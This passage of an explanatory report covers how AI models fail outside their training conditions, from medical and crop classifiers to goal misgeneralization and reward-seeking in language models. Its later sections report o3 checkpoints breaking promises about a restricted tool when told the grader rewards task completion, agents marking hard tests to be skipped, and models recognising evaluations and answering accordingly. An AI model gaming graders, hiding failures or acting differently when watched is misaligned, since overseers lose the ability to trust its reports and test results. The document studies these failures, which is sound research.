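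The FDA's position on performance after launch is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance covering the full life cycle of AI devices. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, still planned to finalise it and had said that developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports a new monitoring contract and says that regulators have had no central way to track how more than 1,600 authorised AI devices perform in use. The American Heart Association (2025) says that FDA review covers only a small portion of the AI tools used in health care.

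In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports that the Council approved the delay on 29 June 2026 and that the later date covers medical devices. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

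Crop and mapping tools usually face no comparable duty. The FDA's definition of a device covers disease "in man or other animals", which leaves out plants. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists examples of high-risk areas under the EU Act, including education, employment and border control, but not farming or land mapping. There may be exceptions, such as maps that help run critical infrastructure.

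The FDA guidance is for manufacturers and doesn't require hospitals to test an authorised model on their own patients, but many hospitals say they do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of US hospitals. The table covers those that used predictive AI.

| Tested with local data for | At least some models | All or most models |
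|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals have tested a model on their own patients. The survey asked about data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test at another hospital in its group. It didn't ask how many patients a test included, so a hospital that checked 20 cases could answer yes. Among hospitals in a group, 76% evaluated accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones.

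### The cost of testing everywhere

Requiring a full test at every new site, the strictest version of this advice, would be hardest on the sites with the least money. Experts must supply the correct answers for the test, and sites often want the model because they are short of experts. A small clinic may never see 138 patients with the disease in question. Meanwhile, patients go without a tool that might have helped. The American Hospital Association, in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), warns that for rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable populations, a technology gap can become a gap in care.

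A small test can detect the worst failures. If a classifier advertised as 95% accurate gets 15 of 30 local leaves right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 33–67%, which is enough to reject the advertised figure. Accuracy fell by more than this in most of the collapses in the crop studies. But a test of 30 leaves can't detect moderate losses. A score of 24 out of 30 gives an interval of 63–90%, so the true accuracy could still be close to 90%.

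The passing score can also depend on what people would use instead of the model. PlantVillage Nuru was right on 65% of cassava leaves, which would be poor for a specialist but was far better than the 18–31% that farmers managed alone. A district with no plant pathologist could reasonably accept an app that isn't accurate enough for a research station.

Sites can also share the expense. Ten clinics with the same cameras and similar patients could run one test together, and a donor or developer could pay for it. Before testing, they could ask for results from comparable sites, as *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends. The clinics may still differ in a way that affects the model's performance, so each should also check a few dozen of its own cases.

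Skipping the test can also harm people who can't easily see the failure. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of those FDA-authorised devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde warns that FDA clearance often allows devices to be sold in poorer countries without any local validation. Populations there may differ most from the training data, which makes local validation more valuable, but it is also harder to afford.

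None of these options works well for rare diseases or small patient groups, where even ten clinics together may not find enough cases to test the model. Clinics could have a person review the model's answers for those patients, if anyone nearby has the skill. Otherwise, they have to choose between a model of unknown accuracy and the care they can already provide.

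## The same failures in general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, learns from broad data and does many tasks that its developers never listed. It writes its answers in words, so it isn't limited to ten tomato labels and can say that a leaf comes from an aubergine. This breadth removes some causes of silent failure, but a good test score still doesn't show what the model has learned.

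### Equal test scores, different models

The two-cue tomato classifier relied on brightness because brightness predicted blight more accurately than rings did in the laboratory. Suppose instead that the photographer never photographed any leaves on the wrong day, and that every blighted leaf has unmistakable rings. Either cue would then be enough to classify every laboratory picture correctly. One network might learn brightness and another the rings, and both would score 100% on held-out pictures. On the farm, the network that learned brightness would be right on half of the leaves, while the one that learned the rings would be right on all of them.

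D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. Let $\ell$ be the penalty for a wrong answer and $P$ the training distribution. Training looks for a model $f$ with a low average penalty,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

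and a held-out test checks the same quantity. If several models have nearly the lowest possible $R_P$ but rely on different cues, neither training nor the test can choose between them. The choice then depends on details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

The original two-cue classifier has a different problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Its best possible held-out score requires the shortcut, so every well-trained copy should have the same defect. To tell the two problems apart, they trained copies that differed only in choices like the random seed, and gave them stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour that the held-out test doesn't measure. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, copies with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

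An ensemble can therefore help with underspecification if its networks happen to rely on different cues, but not with a structural failure, in which they all rely on the same cue.

Those experiments used models built for particular tasks, but the argument applies at least as strongly to general-purpose models, which have many more behaviours that a test might miss. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on new data, but average accuracy isn't enough to predict what a model will do in a particular situation.

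### Vision-language models on hard-to-see objects

To test a general-purpose model on unfamiliar inputs, researchers have to decide what is unfamiliar to it. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that a vision-language model has no fixed list of categories and that most developers don't release their training data. They therefore looked for objects that were weakly connected to the rest of the picture or unusual in form, rather than new categories.

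The benchmark uses labelled pictures from four public collections, two of which show street scenes. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged a picture-name pair if the score was below a threshold or if the name of something else scored higher. Pairs that both models flagged became the hard set, and pairs that only one flagged became an easier set. The final benchmark has about 18,000 hard samples and 22,000 easier ones.

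For each pair, Lin and colleagues asked whether the picture contained the object and also whether it did not, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to work through the information step by step. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs | Ordinary pairs, step by step | Hard pairs, step by step |
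|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% | 64% | 94% | 73% |
| InternVL2-8B | 91% | 59% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 69% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 93% | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85% | 63% | 65% | 64% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary pairs to 65% on hard ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78% and also reduced it slightly on hard ones.

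Reasoning clearly helped Gemini and InternVL2. Gemini improved by giving fewer wrong "yes" answers, but it still correctly answered only about 65% of the hard questions whose answer was "yes". For GPT-4o, Llama and LLaVA-NeXT, the largest losses were on ordinary pairs, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the main explanation. The instruction may have made these models worse at answering yes-or-no questions.

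Lin and colleagues also asked the models to count objects and to compare the counts of two kinds of object. Even on ordinary pairs, where the material was familiar, GPT-4o counted correctly only 48% of the time, though it recognised that an object was present 95% of the time. On hard pairs, these figures fell to 36% and 76%.

It is less clear that the hard pairs are difficult because they are unfamiliar. Two vision-language models had already failed on each pair, so other such models were likely to struggle too. Lin and colleagues also tried using one to four models to select the pairs. Accuracy was generally lowest with two, which they took as a sign that two models were best at picking out the truly unfamiliar cases. That reasoning is partly circular because it treats low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliarity, when a distant bicycle behind a parked van is hard to see however many bicycles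 a model has trained on. They do report evidence that nearly all the open models they checked had few comparable pairs in their training data. People's scores on the same pictures would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

Most of the models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence that broad training left a gap in those models than they are of the gap's current size. AgriPath also suggests a gap, since its vision-language model lost most of its laboratory score in the field, although it held up better than the convolutional network.

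### An agent that runs past the coin

Leaf classifiers and the models in OODBench fail by giving wrong answers. An agent, which takes a series of actions, can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Every level had a different layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

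Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had a different goal. To make "acts as if it had a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One, $p_{agt}(\tau)$, is the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some reward. The other, $p_{dev}(\tau)$, is its probability averaged over programs that pursue nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

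$$p_{agt}(\tau)>p_{dev}(\tau)$$

An agent stuck against a wall would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability, and its path would give no reason to prefer the first explanation.

The coin did influence the CoinRun agent somewhat, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. "Move right" is only the researchers' best description of what the agent learned. They also considered that it might be heading for the wall at the end, but further experiments supported "move right".

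In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. They had learned to pursue keys, which in training had been a means to the reward.

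A crop classifier's failure outside its training domain is usually easier to detect than the CoinRun agent's. AgriPath's laboratory-trained ResNet-50 did so badly in the field that testing it on a few dozen labelled leaves would have exposed the problem. The CoinRun agent still survives, clears obstacles and finishes the level, so someone would notice its failure only by checking whether it collected the coin. The game's score does this automatically, but many real tasks have no such score.

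The contrast is not entirely sharp, because the two-cue classifier still measures brightness well on the farm and could also be described as doing the wrong task competently. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that skill and goal are hard to separate in a model that only assigns labels. The two are distinct in a game, because the rules for moving around don't depend on what earns points.

They also argue that competent failures may be more dangerous than the accidents caused by an agent that has lost its skill, because a skilled agent can reach bad outcomes that an unskilled one could not.

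### When two per cent of counterexamples is enough

More varied training can prevent this failure if the variation separates the intended goal from the shortcut. CoinRun's levels already differed in many ways, but that did not help until the researchers moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels, which made the agent far more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), other researchers repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent found coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the cheese being in the top right corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

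The tomato classifier's laboratory pictures also included 2% counterexamples, in which brightness indicated the wrong label, but the best possible classifier still followed brightness. The results differ because the intended cue is less reliable for the tomato leaves. Reaching the coin earns the reward in every level, so "go to the coin" is a better rule than "go right" once the two differ in any level. Symptoms indicate the right label on only 90% of leaves, while brightness does so on 98%. Brightness would have to be wrong on more than 10% of leaves before the best classifier followed the symptoms.

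In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, CoinRun was underspecified, while the tomato collection had a structural conflict. A few well-chosen examples can resolve underspecification, but resolving a structural conflict requires either enough new data to make the shortcut worse than the intended cue, or a better intended cue, such as a sharper picture of the rings.

### Models that follow the grader

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores their output. A model might learn another shortcut here, doing what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with CoinRun and with the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. In all three cases, the model can produce the right output in training for the wrong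 reason.

The researchers define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes. To test for it, they fine-tuned models on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

They trained two copies of each model. In one version of the test, the first copy's documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents say the reverse. The measure is

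$$\text{grader gap}=r_1-r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use list comprehensions. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the documents merely made both copies think of list comprehensions more often, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat, so the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular.

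Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of these documents. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty. The experiment therefore shows a growing dependence on the grader, not a steady rise in dishonesty.

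The late checkpoint would look honest to an evaluator if it had learned that honesty earned the reward, but it broke most of its promises when given the opposite information. A score of 91% kept promises would be accurate for the test conditions but would poorly predict the checkpoint's behavior when those conditions change.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how the team checked the method. They trained three models to favour the user, the grader or the developer, and on short Python tasks the largest gap was always for the party the model had been trained to favour. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. It changed far less in a similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less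 strongly.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both findings could be right. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would normally get. Højmark and colleagues think this training may not remove the problem, because it could teach a model what graders reward in more situations without changing its tendency to follow the graders.

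### How varied training could spread a strategy

Moving the coin fixed the agent's behaviour in CoinRun because it made "go right" fail. Developers can't as easily create tasks where "do what the grader rewards" fails. A model that follows the grader scores as well as one that follows the developer's intent when the grader is correct, and scores higher when the grader makes a mistake. Adding more tasks with the same kind of grader therefore doesn't penalise reward-seeking, although it may remove many other shortcuts.

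A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, originally from evolutionary biology, to track this. In a simple case where training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success $w$, the share of attempts with a trait changes by

$$\Delta T=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without, and $\bar w$ is average success. Suppose a coding agent reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. Average success is 52% and the covariance is $0.2\times0.8\times0.1=0.016$, so the share rises by 3.1 points, to 23.1%. After ten rounds at the same success rates, it would be about 61%.

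The researchers tested the equation with a trait that correlated with the quality of an action but was not part of the reward. The equation tracked the trait's spread very closely. A trait that appeared in none of the initial attempts could not spread, however useful it might have been.

*Physics of RL* adds the effect of variety, using a simplified mathematical model. Let $p_i$ be the share of attempts in environment $i$ that involve reasoning about reward. If such attempts earn $a_i$ on average and the others earn $b_i$, the expected reward is

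$$R_i=p_i a_i+(1-p_i)b_i$$

When $a_i$ is larger than $b_i$, training raises $p_i$. But training also improves the skills specific to that environment, which raises $b_i$ and can close the gap while reward-seeking is still rare. This often happens when there is only one environment. With hundreds of environments, practice in one does little for the specific skills needed in the others, while a habit of reasoning about reward can carry over to all of them. In the model, even a very rare habit can become dominant if training is varied enough.

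This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) studies how traits in general spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to test qualitative arguments about how training changes models, including the argument that variety favours reward-seeking.

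Training on many environments should also favour desirable strategies that work across them, such as careful arithmetic, checking one's work and reading the instructions closely. Whether it favours reward-seeking over doing what the user meant depends on how often the two earn different rewards, and so partly on how often graders are wrong. Better graders would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking, even if they couldn't show which strategy a model had learned.

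### Where the comparison with narrow models holds

The best argument against applying the lessons of narrow models to general-purpose models is that broad training makes many new conditions familiar. A model trained on photographs from thousands of cameras is unlikely to fail because a farmer buys a new phone. GPT-4o, for example, did about as well on corn leaves without fine-tuning as after fine-tuning on apples. A user may never take such a model outside its training domain the way they would by giving a tomato classifier an aubergine.

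But that user can't easily tell when they have left the training domain. The makers of a tomato classifier can describe their training pictures, and Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability needs only a list of training plots and their measurements. When a model's training data are vast and mostly secret, nobody outside the company can run such a check. Properly external tests are also hard to find, because the training data may include the test questions or close variants of them. Similarity to training can change behaviour as well as scores. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on ordinary habits in a chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. If so, a test in one of these settings would be weak evidence about behaviour in the other.

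General-purpose models can also respond with a question, such as which crop is in the picture, or with "I can't tell." This is an advantage over a closed list of labels, but OODBench's yes-or-no questions didn't allow such responses. How much they help depends on how much more often the model expresses doubt about wrong answers than about right ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 local cases. If it expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong answers and five of the 80 right ones, a person who checks those 20 cases can catch most of the errors. If it expresses doubt about three of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, the rate is 15% in both groups, so the warnings don't help find errors. A clinic or farm can measure these rates with the same labelled cases it uses to measure accuracy.

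When the model expresses no doubt, a fluent answer can be harder to question than a bare label. "Early blight, 94%" gives the farmer only a label and a score, while a chatbot may add a paragraph on the rings, the humid weather and the right fungicide. That paragraph can be well written and consistent with the diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong. A coding agent can hide an error even more thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues mention a tendency to mark difficult software tests to be skipped, so that the report shows no failed tests.

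Users can still test a general-purpose model in its new setting. A clinic that wants a chatbot to summarise referral letters can collect 100 of its own letters and have a doctor check the summaries, much as it would test a classifier. The result applies only to summarising referral letters, so the clinic would need another test before using the chatbot to suggest doses.

Unlike the crop and hospital models, a language model may answer differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of language models, including GPT-5.5, that recognised a choice between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and answered accordingly. The silent trial of the kidney model worked because the model received ordinary patients' images through the ordinary route. A trial of a chatbot or an agent needs the same realism, partly because obvious signs of an evaluation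 could change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.
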